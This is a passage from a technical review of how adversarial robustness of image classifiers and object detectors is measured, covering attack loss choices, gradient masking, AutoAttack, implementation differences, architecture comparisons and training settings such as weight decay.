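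If the true class has a logit of 2 and the other two classes have logits of 1 and 0, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 doesn't change it. The loss becomes positive once another class overtakes the true one. One 2020 model had 89.5% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.5% under APGD with DLR and five restarts.

Averaged over 43 models, changing the attack's loss lowered robust accuracy more than adapting its step size did. Switching from the fixed-step attack that most often did best to APGD lowered average robust accuracy by 0.8 points under cross-entropy and 1.9 points under DLR. Switching APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by 5.5 points. Part of that 5.5-point drop comes from models on which cross-entropy attacks barely lower accuracy, so the drop is smaller for a typical adversarially trained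 model.

The attacker must also choose between targeted and untargeted search. Carlini and colleagues explain that an untargeted search usually lowers the score of the correct class, while a targeted search raises the score of one particular wrong class. They add that trying several wrong classes in turn can work better than an untargeted search, even though an untargeted attack should be at least as easy, since any successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Croce and Hein found that APGD with DLR was more effective against 35 of 36 models with nine target classes than with five untargeted runs.

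The choice between an untargeted and a targeted attack can alone reverse a comparison. A 2020 model by Kim and Wang is 2.4 points ahead of the Mądry model under the untargeted attack but 8.4 points behind it under the targeted attack.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

The vanishing cross-entropy gradient is an example of gradient masking, in which a model looks robust when it isn't because its gradients fail to guide the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause this. The defence may use an operation that has no useful gradient. It may make random choices, so that the gradient for one choice is wrong for the next. Or it may pass the image through such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

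"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose white-box robustness was claimed but not proven. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The defence's developers built a version of PGD for it, trained their model against that attack, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

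Athalye and colleagues attacked the same defence, using the encoding to compute the model's output but replacing it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% in their tests, so the defence was 17 points worse than that baseline, although it had appeared to be 33 points better. They attribute this to the model having trained against a weak attack and not learned to resist a stronger one.

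Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still defeated all 13 recent defences they chose. Many of the defence papers had reused an adaptive attack from earlier work without examining whether it suited the new defence.

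Their first case, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs survive, so the loss jumps and the gradient is valid only very close to the current point. The developers reported 50.0% accuracy at 8/255 for an adversarially trained version, using attacks with 20 to 40 steps and no restarts.

Tramèr and colleagues first increased the number of PGD steps to 400, but the loss fluctuated without reliably improving. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, which smoothed out the jumps and gave a direction that was valid over a larger region. After 100 of these steps, accuracy was 0.16%.

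Another defence tried to detect adversarial images by adding random noise and checking whether the logits changed unusually. Its reported detection rate was 71.4%. When PGD maximises the usual loss, it tends to produce images that the model classifies with abnormal confidence, which makes them easy to detect. Tramèr and colleagues beat the defence mainly by changing the loss. They used PGD to match the logits of an ordinary image from another class, averaging over the noise. The new attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of the images.

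### Checks that an attack is working

Some results are impossible for a good attack, so they reveal a bad one. Carlini and colleagues, and Athalye and colleagues before them, recommend several checks:

- More steps must not raise robust accuracy, and an attack with many steps must do at least as well as FGSM's single step.
- A larger budget must not raise robust accuracy, because every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255.
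- A white-box attack must do at least as well as a black-box attack.
- Random sampling within the budget must not find adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- An attack with an unlimited budget must succeed on every image.

The third check shows the problem with the Zhang–Wang model. Square, a black-box attack, leaves 59.1% accuracy, while APGD with cross-entropy leaves 64.4%. On the Mądry model, APGD is the stronger attack, as it should be, leaving 44.8% compared with 53.1% for Square. The original results for thermometer encoding included similar evidence. Adversarial examples made for a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left 80%.

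A check can also fail for a simpler reason. Many implementations return the last image they tried, even if an earlier one had already fooled the model, so extra steps can undo a success and raise accuracy. Keeping the best image found so far prevents this, but accuracy then can't rise with more steps in a single run, which makes the first check less informative.

An attack that fails any of these checks is inadequate, but it may still be inadequate if it passes them all. Carlini and colleagues warn that some ineffective defences would probably satisfy their whole list. Tramèr and colleagues completely defeated the noise-based detector with their own attack, although they saw no clear warning sign in its published evaluation.

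### AutoAttack

AutoAttack's main component, APGD, replaces the fixed step size of PGD with a rule:

1. Begin with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole budget in one step.
2. After each gradient step, combine the new move with a quarter of the previous one.
3. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there.
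4. After each halving, continue from the best point found so far.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack therefore explores widely at first and then searches more finely. The user chooses only the number of steps.

AutoAttack runs APGD with cross-entropy, then APGD with DLR against nine target classes, then FAB against nine target classes, and then Square with 5,000 queries. All the white-box runs take 100 steps. Running the attacks in sequence is stricter than taking the lowest of four separate scores. If one attack fools a model on images 1 to 3 out of ten and another fools it on images 3 to 5, the model's accuracy is 70% under either attack alone but 50% when both are run in sequence.

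For 48 of the 49 models, AutoAttack gave a lower score than the published one. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence and did not claim it to be the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack is still in use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it at several ℓ∞ budgets on 1,024 images and attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, diverse attacks and automatic convergence checks. These checks are limited, because APGD shortens its steps when progress stalls but stops at 100 steps even if more would help. The doubling test is therefore still worthwhile.

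Melis and colleagues tested how much each of AutoAttack's four attacks contributes by adding them one at a time. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four models. Three were adversarially trained: a WideResNet (M1), a PreActResNet-18 (M2) and a vision transformer (M3). The fourth was a k-Winners-Take-All network (M4). The table shows robust accuracy at 8/255 without random starts, converted from their attack success rates. The last column gives the number of forward and backward passes per image on M1.

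| Attacks used | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | Passes (M1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, CE | 71.4% | 61.2% | 59.7% | 35.7% | 196 |
| + APGD, targeted DLR | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.2% | 24.4% | 1,440 |
| + FAB | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.1% | 24.4% | 3,290 |
| + Square | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.1% | 13.5% | 6,683 |

For the first three models, the two APGD attacks lower robust accuracy nearly as much as the full sequence, with about a fifth of the computation. For M4, Square lowers it by another 11 points. Melis and colleagues therefore recommend the two APGD attacks for standard robust models and the full sequence for models suspected of gradient masking.

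This advice is sensible for testing another model of a well-understood type. It is riskier for a new method, because researchers may not know whether the method masks gradients until they have run the attacks that would reveal it. The evidence is also limited to four models on one dataset. On the nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, Square was the most effective of the four attacks or tied for most effective.

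M4 also shows that even the full AutoAttack sequence, a diverse standard attack, can overestimate robust accuracy by more than 10 points, which is larger than most gains that papers report. AutoAttack left 13.5% accuracy in this study and 18.5% in Croce and Hein's test of a k-Winners-Take-All model, whereas the adaptive attack of Tramèr and colleagues left 0.16%. All three tests used the same defence, but perhaps not exactly the same network.

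### Implementations of the same attack

Attacks with the same name can differ in strength. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks from six software libraries and the original developers' code. They tested the attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, kept the default settings where possible, and allowed each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They report 815 experiments, but the breakdown in their extended version adds up to 650.

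To score an attack on a model, they compare its accuracy curve with the curve of an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest perturbation that any implementation found for each image. Let ρ be the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ the budget at which the best attack's curve reaches zero. The score, which they call local optimality, is

(ρ·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ·ε₀ − area under the best attack's curve).

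Suppose ρ is 90% and ε₀ is 10/255, so ρ·ε₀ is 900 in units of percent times 1/255. If the area is 420 for the attack and 300 for the best attack, the attack scores (900 − 420)/(900 − 300) = 80%. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%. An attack's global optimality is its average score over the models.

For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the targeted and untargeted versions of APGD scored highest, at 97.6% and 97.5%, compared with 93.2% for the best ordinary PGD and 62.9% for FGSM. But the ART library's implementation of APGD scored only 77.5%. Under ℓ1, the original code scored 90.9% and ART's scored 25.6%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the number of random starts, which was five in ART and one in the original. The extra restarts used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller perturbations.

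On ImageNet, the original code scored only 39.1% under ℓ∞, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97.0%. Given the results above, the likely reason is that the original code used cross-entropy by default and AdvLib used DLR. No attack that ranked first under any norm used a fixed step size. No attack reached 100%, so combining attacks would still improve an evaluation.

These scores measure what an attack achieves within 2,000 passes. ART's five restarts might be an advantage if more passes were allowed. To interpret a gain measured with "APGD at 8/255", a reader also needs to know the library and its version, the loss, the number of steps and the number of restarts.

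### Attack cost and robustness at convergence

A gain at a fixed number of steps can mean that the new model resists more perturbations, or only that the attack needs longer to find them. In an invented example, let robust accuracy after K steps be

baseline: 40 + 45·(1/2)^(K/5)
new model: 40 + 45·(1/2)^(K/20).

After 20 attack steps, the baseline has 42.8% robust accuracy and the new model has 62.5%, an apparent gain of 19.7 points. The gain falls to 1.4 points after 100 steps and 0.04 after 200. Both models are equally robust at convergence, but the new one takes four times as many steps to break.

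True robust accuracy does not depend on how long an attack takes to find a harmful perturbation. Athalye and colleagues argue that if two defences are otherwise equal but an attack takes one second on the first and ten on the second, robustness has not increased. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. When Melis and colleagues ran the full AutoAttack on the PreActResNet-18, it took about 550 seconds for 1,000 images, roughly half a second per image. Even if that time increased tenfold, a white-box attacker would need only about five seconds per image.

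Making an attack require more queries or time is useful when something outside the model limits the attacker. A black-box attacker may have to send every query to a service that charges per query, limits the query rate or blocks suspicious accounts. If the service allows 1,000 queries and an attack typically needs 4,000, the defence prevents many attacks that would otherwise succeed. Time can also be a limit, for instance when an attacker has to alter live video before the next frame arrives. Neither limit helps much against an attacker who has a copy of the model and can prepare the perturbation in advance.

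A claim about how much computation it takes to break a model needs its own measurement, such as the number of queries the most efficient attack needs to fool the model on half of the images. One slow attack is not enough evidence, because another may be fast. APGD with cross-entropy left the 2020 model with 89.5% accuracy, so a researcher who tried only that loss might have concluded that breaking the model would take a huge amount of computation, but changing the loss broke it within a few hundred steps.

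To support a claim about robustness at convergence, a paper needs to plot the gain against the number of attack steps until both models' accuracies are flat, using more than one loss and at least one attack designed for the new model. If the gain shrinks towards zero with more steps, as it does in a person-tracking study examined in a later section, the early lead shows at most that the new model takes more computation to attack. If the gain levels off above zero, the remaining question is whether the attack is stuck on the new model.

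## Network architecture: whether a gain carries over

The attack gap and the accuracy curve both depend on the network, so changing the architecture can change a comparison even when the attack stays the same. Researchers have argued about which architecture is more robust, mostly for transformers and convolutional networks. Far fewer studies directly address whether a defence that improves one architecture also improves another, although this matters more to someone who wants to use a published defence on a different network.

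### Transformers and convolutional networks

Convolutional networks such as ResNet pass small filters over the image, so each early feature depends only on nearby pixels. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and uses attention to update each patch's features with information from all the other patches.

In 2021, two groups reported that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks (CNNs). Shao and colleagues found that convolutions could make a network easier to attack, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that transformers with enough pre-training coped better with corrupted and unusual images. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) objected that these comparisons were unfair. They set a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters against a ViT-B with about 86 million, and the two models could also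 differ in training data, number of epochs (passes through the training set) and augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as distorting them or mixing two together).

Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small ViT with 22 million parameters. After 100 epochs of ordinary training on ImageNet, the two had almost the same clean accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%. Under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, DeiT-S scored 22.1% and ResNet-50 scored 17.8%. At 4/255 both scored zero. They then trained both models adversarially at 4/255, using one step of PGD, and also tried a ResNet-50 with a different activation function, the non-linear function that follows most layers. ResNet normally uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner at zero. Transformers use GELU, which is similar but smooth.

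| Network | Activation | Clean | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 38.7% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 44.0% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 44.0% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

The transformer's lead of 9.1 points under AutoAttack disappears when the ResNet gets the transformer's activation function.

The two training recipes were still not identical. Each network kept its own optimiser and augmentation, because exchanging them worked badly. The transformer's optimiser made ResNet-50's training collapse. DeiT-S did train with the ResNet recipe, but its accuracy under 100 steps of PGD fell from 40.3% to 31.9%. These results allow three different comparisons under the same attack:

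- With separate recipes and the usual activation functions, DeiT-S leads by 8.1 points.
- With separate recipes and GELU in both networks, they are level.
- With the ResNet recipe and GELU in both, ResNet-50 leads by 8.4 points.

Bai and colleagues base their conclusion on the second comparison. This seems right for choosing a network, since nobody would deploy a transformer with a training recipe that doesn't suit it. But the recipe changes along with the network, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention.

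They found a similar reversal with an attack that covers up to 10% of the image with textured patches. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. Adding two of the transformer's augmentations to ResNet-50's training raised its score to 52.4%.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, repeated the comparison with a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXt, and much better training. They started from ordinary ImageNet classifiers, used heavy augmentation, and replaced each network's first layer with several small convolutions, which they call a convolutional stem. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 on 5,000 images for networks with this stem.

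| Size | Parameters, ConvNeXt and ViT (millions) | 50 epochs, ConvNeXt and ViT | 250–300 epochs, ConvNeXt and ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 28.6 and 22.8 | 47.5% and 44.0% | 49.5% and 48.1% |
| Medium | 50.3 and 39.5 | 52.4% and 48.8% | not measured |
| Large | 88.8 and 87.1 | 54.4% and 52.6% | 56.1% and 54.7% |

ConvNeXt leads in every case, but the small ConvNeXt's lead falls from 3.5 points to 1.4 with longer training. At 50 epochs, the lead is smallest for the large networks, the only pair with nearly equal parameter counts. The order reverses when the norm changes to ℓ2. With a budget of 2, the large ViT scores 56.3% after the longer training and the large ConvNeXt scores 49.1%, although neither network was trained on ℓ2 attacks. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither architecture is clearly better.

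The findings of the broadest recent comparison, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), are more favourable to convolution. The researchers adversarially fine-tuned each of 40 pre-trained backbones, ranging from 5 to 90 million parameters, on six small datasets. They then measured accuracy on clean images, on images with common corruptions such as blur, and under AutoAttack in three norms. A convolutional network came first on all six datasets, and the best configuration overall was a ConvNeXt-B.

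The full results are less clear. Three of the backbones, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B, have 80 to 90 million parameters and supervised pre-training on the same two versions of ImageNet. With the same fine-tuning loss, their average accuracy over all 30 measurements is 56.7% for ConvNeXt-B, 25.9% for ViT-B and 60.2% for Swin-B. Swin-B is a transformer that computes attention within small windows, and its accuracy is much closer to that of ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, than to that of ViT-B, the other transformer. A score based on ranks puts ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B almost level. However, the comparison included seven sets of pre-trained weights for ConvNeXt-B and one for Swin-B, which gave ConvNeXt-B more chances to come first.

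Reviews from 2026 mostly accept the criticism by Bai and colleagues. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) attributes many early claims to unfair comparisons, and adds that ViTs are more fragile in adversarial training. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a regularisation method from 2024 that makes ViTs more robust than convolutional networks. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general advantage for either family. Singh and colleagues list four adversarially trained ViT-S networks from different studies. All four have the same number of parameters, but their robust accuracies range from 36.6% to 44.0%, a larger spread than any difference between the two families in the table above.

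### What changes along with the architecture

Comparisons of architectures are hard to interpret because other properties usually change at the same time. The table shows how much some of these properties can matter at 4/255. The activation result comes from Bai and colleagues and the others from Singh and colleagues.

| What changes | Effect on robust accuracy | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
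| Parameters | ConvNeXt, 28.6 to 88.8 million: +6.9 points | Match the sizes, or compare at several sizes |
| Starting weights | Ordinary ImageNet classifier instead of random weights: +4.5 on ConvNeXt-T, +7.3 on ViT-S | Use the same pre-training data and method |
| Activation function | ReLU to GELU in ResNet-50: +9.1 | Use the same function in both networks |
| Input resolution | 224 to 256 pixels on ConvNeXt-B: +1.2 | Test both at the same resolution, or at several |
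| Length of training | 50 to 300 epochs: +2.1 on ConvNeXt-T, +4.8 on ViT-S | Train each until more epochs stop helping |

Resolution needs particular care because it also changes the threat model. Under a fixed ℓ∞ budget, a larger image gives the attacker more values to change. Singh and colleagues nevertheless found that accuracy at 4/255 rose slightly with resolution, probably because the networks also became more accurate on clean images. At 8/255 the stronger attack outweighed this benefit, and ConvNeXt-B's accuracy fell from 30.4% at 224 pixels to 27.9% at 320. Under ℓ2, by contrast, a fixed budget spread over more pixels allows a smaller change to each, so the budget must grow in proportion to the image's width to remain equally strong per pixel.

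A network can gain parameters through width (more features in each layer) or depth (more layers). Mądry and colleagues found that the smallest networks could not learn from adversarial training. Larger networks still benefit from added size. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) lists two CIFAR-10 models trained with the same type of recipe. The ResNet-18 has a robust accuracy of 55.5% at 8/255, and the WideResNet-34-10, which has 34 layers and is ten times as wide as a basic ResNet, has 60.3%. The second model is both wider and deeper, so this comparison can't show how much of the 4.8-point gain comes from each. The same WideResNet trained with TRADES has only 53.1%, so the choice of recipe made a larger difference than the choice of network.

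The training recipe is the hardest property to control. One approach is to train every network the same way, as *Defense That Attacks* (2025) did with 36 convolutional and transformer architectures. This removes differences between recipes but favours whichever architecture the shared recipe suits. In an extreme example, DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy under five steps of PGD when Bai and colleagues applied strong augmentation from the first epoch, but about 44% when they introduced it gradually over ten epochs.

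The alternative is to tune each network separately with equal effort, which can mean the same number of trials or the same computing time. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* allowed 140 minutes of tuning per configuration. A large network completes fewer trials in that time than a small one, so it may end up further from its best settings. Equal numbers of trials would avoid this but give large networks much more computation. Tuning should at least include the learning rate and the length of training. The next section covers other parts of the recipe, such as weight decay and early stopping.

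Robust models from a single source may still be trained differently. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four ImageNet classifiers, all trained with three-step PGD and the same perturbation budget of 4/255. Three were trained for 300 epochs with strong augmentation, while the fourth, a ResNet-101, had a shorter schedule and a different optimiser. If the ResNet-101 behaves differently from the others, the cause could be its architecture or its training.

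### The interaction between defence and architecture

To know whether a defence carries over, researchers need four measurements: a baseline and a defended model on each of two architectures. Let G(A) be the defence's gain on architecture A and G(B) its gain on B. The interaction between defence and architecture is

I = G(B) − G(A).

An invented example shows how it works.

| | Architecture A | Architecture B |
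|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 48% |
| With the defence | 46% | 49% |
| Gain | +6 | +1 |

The interaction I is 1 − 6 = −5 points; if it were zero, the gain would carry over in full. B is more robust than A in both rows, and the defence helps on both architectures, but a paper that tested only A would report six times the gain on B. The interaction is also the change in B's lead over A, which falls from 8 points to 3.

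The interaction is harder to measure than the gain. If the four scores have independent sampling errors, each with a standard deviation of s, the interaction has a standard deviation of 2s. With 1,000 images and scores near 50%, that is about 3.2 points, although testing all four models on the same images usually reduces it. The interaction also depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or relative to the original score. If a defence raises one network from 40% to 44% and another from 20% to 22%, the interaction is −2 points, but it is zero in relative terms because both scores rise by a tenth.

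In Singh and colleagues' results, the gain from heavy augmentation depends on the architecture. Adding it to 50 epochs of adversarial training raised ConvNeXt-T from 41.6% to 46.5%, but ViT-S only from 39.1% to 39.2%. The 4.8-point difference between these gains is well above the sampling error for 5,000 images, which is at most about 1.4 points. The resolution layout seems a more likely cause than attention, because heavy augmentation also lowered the accuracy of isotropic ConvNeXt by 0.4 points. That network uses convolutions, but like a ViT it keeps the same resolution from its first block to its last. Singh and colleagues also found that these networks need longer training to benefit from heavy augmentation, so a gain that fails to appear on a new architecture may still appear with more epochs.

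The gain from the convolutional stem depends on the architecture, the attack norm and the training recipe. Under ℓ∞, across four recipes, the stem added 2.6 to 5.2 points to ViT-S but only 0.5 to 1.0 to ConvNeXt-T. Under ℓ2, it added 11.3, 0.0, 9.7 and 10.4 points to ConvNeXt-T, so a test with only the second recipe would have suggested that the stem didn't help this network.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* lets us do the same calculation for a loss function, on many more backbones. It compares classic adversarial training with TRADES, which adds the loss on clean images to a penalty for any difference between the model's predictions on clean and perturbed images. Averaged over the six datasets and five kinds of test, the gain from TRADES is positive on 34 of the 40 backbones, with a median of about 7 points. But it ranges from −6.5 points on a robustly pre-trained ResNet-50 to +32.6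 on CoaT-tiny, a small network that combines attention with convolution.

Architecture explains only part of this range. The study includes four versions of ConvNeXt-T that differ only in their pre-training, and TRADES raises their scores over classic training by 4.7, 6.5, 13.6 and 25.1 points. The largest gain occurs because classic training scores much lower on that version than on two of the other three, which may mean that tuning found poor settings for that run. The researchers also fixed the weight of the TRADES penalty at 1 for every backbone, so that TRADES would not have an extra parameter to tune. This makes the comparison with classic training fairer, but the results only show how the gain from TRADES carries over at that weight, which may suit some backbones better than others.

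Researchers usually test new defences on a few backbones. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SCP, a method that perturbs each training image in the direction that changes the model's predicted probabilities fastest. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

| Training method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
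|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 62.4% | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| TRADES | 64.9% | 67.3% | 64.7% |
| Best of eight baselines | 65.1% | 67.4% | 67.8% |
| SCP | 70.5% | 71.5% | 72.5% |
| Gain of SCP over TRADES | +5.5 | +4.2 | +7.8 |
| Gain of SCP over the best baseline | +5.4 | +4.1 | +4.7 |

SCP's gain over TRADES nearly doubles from ResNet-34 to ResNet-50, mostly because TRADES gets worse. PGD also gets worse with the added layers, while SCP improves. The gain over each network's best baseline varies much less. All three networks had the same learning rate and number of epochs, which may have suited the baselines less well on ResNet-50. The table shows that the gain carries over between ResNets under ℓ2. The training threat model remains untested, because Wei and colleagues trained the models against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 but did not run AutoAttack under that norm.

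On ViT-B/16, Wei and colleagues report lower accuracy for every training method and say that the architecture weakens SCP. They suggest two causes: CIFAR-10 is too small to train a ViT from scratch, and the ViT's gradients are noisier. To support the second, they measured how much the average gradient size varied between batches, relative to its mean. This was 0.345 for the ViT, 0.247 for ResNet-18 and 0.268 for DenseNet-121, another convolutional network. But SCP uses only the sign of its perturbation direction, so variation in the gradient's size is weak evidence that the direction is wrong. More relevant is their finding that the ViT's estimated direction is less stable. It is hard to infer much from either explanation about a ViT that starts from pre-trained weights.

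The choice of baseline can cause the same problem across architecture families. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* tests a defence against catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness that can occur during fast adversarial training. The defence helped on two convolutional networks and a small ViT, but the strongest competing method changed to R-FGSM on the ViT, possibly because the larger perturbations of another method, N-FGSM, disrupted the transformer's training. A gain over one fixed baseline can therefore grow on a new architecture because the baseline does not suit that architecture.

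### Re-tuning the attack

The measured interaction includes an attack gap for each of the four models, and an attack developed on one architecture may leave a larger gap on another. The difference is small in results from Bai and colleagues, where 100 steps of PGD leave 5.9 points more accuracy than AutoAttack on the ResNet-50 with ReLU, and 4.8 points more on both the GELU version and DeiT-S. Using PGD alone would therefore understate the benefit of GELU by about one point.

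The problem is much worse if researchers test one network with images perturbed to fool another. Wei and colleagues ran AutoAttack on three ResNet-18 models and then tested the resulting images on a DenseNet-121 trained with SCP. These images fooled the DenseNet on between 5% and 6% of the pictures it normally classified correctly, compared with about 15% when they ran AutoAttack on it directly. The transferred perturbations were computed from the ResNets' gradients, so many of them didn't exploit the DenseNet's weaknesses.

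A fair comparison keeps the norm, budget, test images and resolution the same, but chooses the other attack settings separately for each network, including the number and size of steps, the loss function and any special parameters. For example, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) examines how concentrated a perturbation should be. It chooses this setting separately for each robust classifier, including two convolutional networks and a transformer, instead of reusing values from ordinary models. Separate tuning could still give one network a stronger attack if researchers put more effort into tuning for that network. Running every attack on every network, and counting an image as robust only if all the attacks fail, reduces this risk.

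### Detection transformers

Re-tuning is more complicated for object detection because the model has more outputs. It must predict a box and a class for each object. The Detection Transformer (DETR) uses a ResNet to extract features from the image, then a transformer to turn them into boxes and classes, refining its predictions over several layers. Because the ResNet is a convolutional network, an attack on DETR doesn't test attention alone.

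In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) attacked four versions of DETR. These use ResNet-50 or ResNet-101, with or without dilation, which gives the transformer a more detailed feature map. The attacks adapted from image classification used only the predicted classes. They also designed an attack for DETR that targets box positions and the predictions of the intermediate layers. The table shows average precision on 5,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when detections have the right class and an accurate box.

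| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DETR attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.420 | 0.188 | 0.070 | 0.084 |
| ResNet-50, dilated | 0.433 | 0.203 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.435 | 0.195 | 0.060 | 0.063 |
| ResNet-101, dilated | 0.449 | 0.205 | 0.063 | 0.034 |

FGSM takes one step of 0.1, or about 25/255, while PGD takes ten steps of the same size but its total perturbation is limited to 10/255. FGSM does much less damage despite its larger perturbation.

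Dilation makes almost no difference under PGD, but under the DETR attack the dilated models have little more than half the precision of the others. This doesn't prove that dilation makes a detector less robust, because the DETR attack has no fixed budget. The comparison depends on the data as well as the attack. On KITTI, a set of driving scenes, PGD was stronger than the DETR attack on all four models, and dilation had no consistent effect under either attack.

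Nazeri and colleagues also tested whether images made to fool DETR would fool Faster R-CNN, a detector without a transformer. They measured transfer by expressing the second detector's loss of precision as a percentage of the first's. On COCO, PGD images made for the basic ResNet-50 version of DETR transferred to the other three DETR models at 106% to 109%, but to Faster R-CNN at only 55%. Images from the attack designed for DETR transferred less well, at 87% to 99.5% to the other DETR models and 43.5% to Faster R-CNN.

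These figures do not show that Faster R-CNN is more robust, because Nazeri and colleagues never attacked it directly. They suggest combining two different detectors as a defence, since the same perturbation is less likely to fool both. This could help against an attacker who knows only one detector, but an attacker who knows both can optimise a perturbation against their combined loss.

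## Training settings and random variation

Two networks with the same architecture can differ by several points of robust accuracy under the same attack because their developers used different values for ordinary training settings. These include the learning rate (how far each update moves the network's weights), the batch size (how many images each update uses), the number of epochs and the loss weights, which the next section covers. Papers seldom present such settings as part of the defence. Even training runs with identical settings differ somewhat by chance.

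### Weight decay and other routine settings

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings of 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, and training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs. The methods also differed in weight decay, which discourages large weights by shrinking every weight slightly at each update. Four methods used 1×10⁻⁴, nine used 2×10⁻⁴ and eight used 5×10⁻⁴.

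Pang and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by training networks with PGD at 8/255 and changing one setting at a time. The table shows the effects in percentage points. WRN-34-10 is the WideResNet from the previous section.

| Change | Network | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 1×10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁴ | WRN-34-10 | +0.2 | +7.2 | +5.8 |
| Twice the width | WRN-34-10 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +1.1 |
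| Label smoothing (a target below 100% for the true class) | WRN-34-10 | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Adam instead of SGD as the optimiser | ResNet-18 | +0.7 | −4.7 | −4.5 |
| Ending the training attack early on each image | ResNet-18 | +4.0 | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| Raising the learning rate gradually at the start | ResNet-18 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Tuning weight decay adds about five times as much robust accuracy as doubling the width. Weight decay hardly affects clean accuracy, however, so researchers who tuned it on clean images would have picked 2×10⁻⁴, where clean accuracy is only slightly higher than at the other two values, and lost 3.5 points under AutoAttack.

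Some settings need to be adjusted together. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered the WRN-34-10's accuracy under PGD by 6.4 points when the learning rate stayed the same, but by only 1.1 points when the learning rate rose in proportion. The measured effect of a setting can also depend on the attack used for evaluation. Ending the training attack early barely lowers accuracy under ten-step PGD but lowers it by 2.5 points under AutoAttack.

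Weight decay affects results partly because networks with low weight decay start to overfit earlier. This isn't the whole explanation, because 5×10⁻⁴ remained the best value when Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate before overfitting began. Raising weight decay from 2×10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁴ also helped some training methods more than others. It added 3.5 points to PGD training and 2.9 to TRADES, but only 1.1 to FastAT and 1.4 to FreeAT, which need less computation. The measured gap between PGD training and FastAT therefore depends on weight decay, which isn't part of either method's definition, and this increase changed it by 2.4 points.

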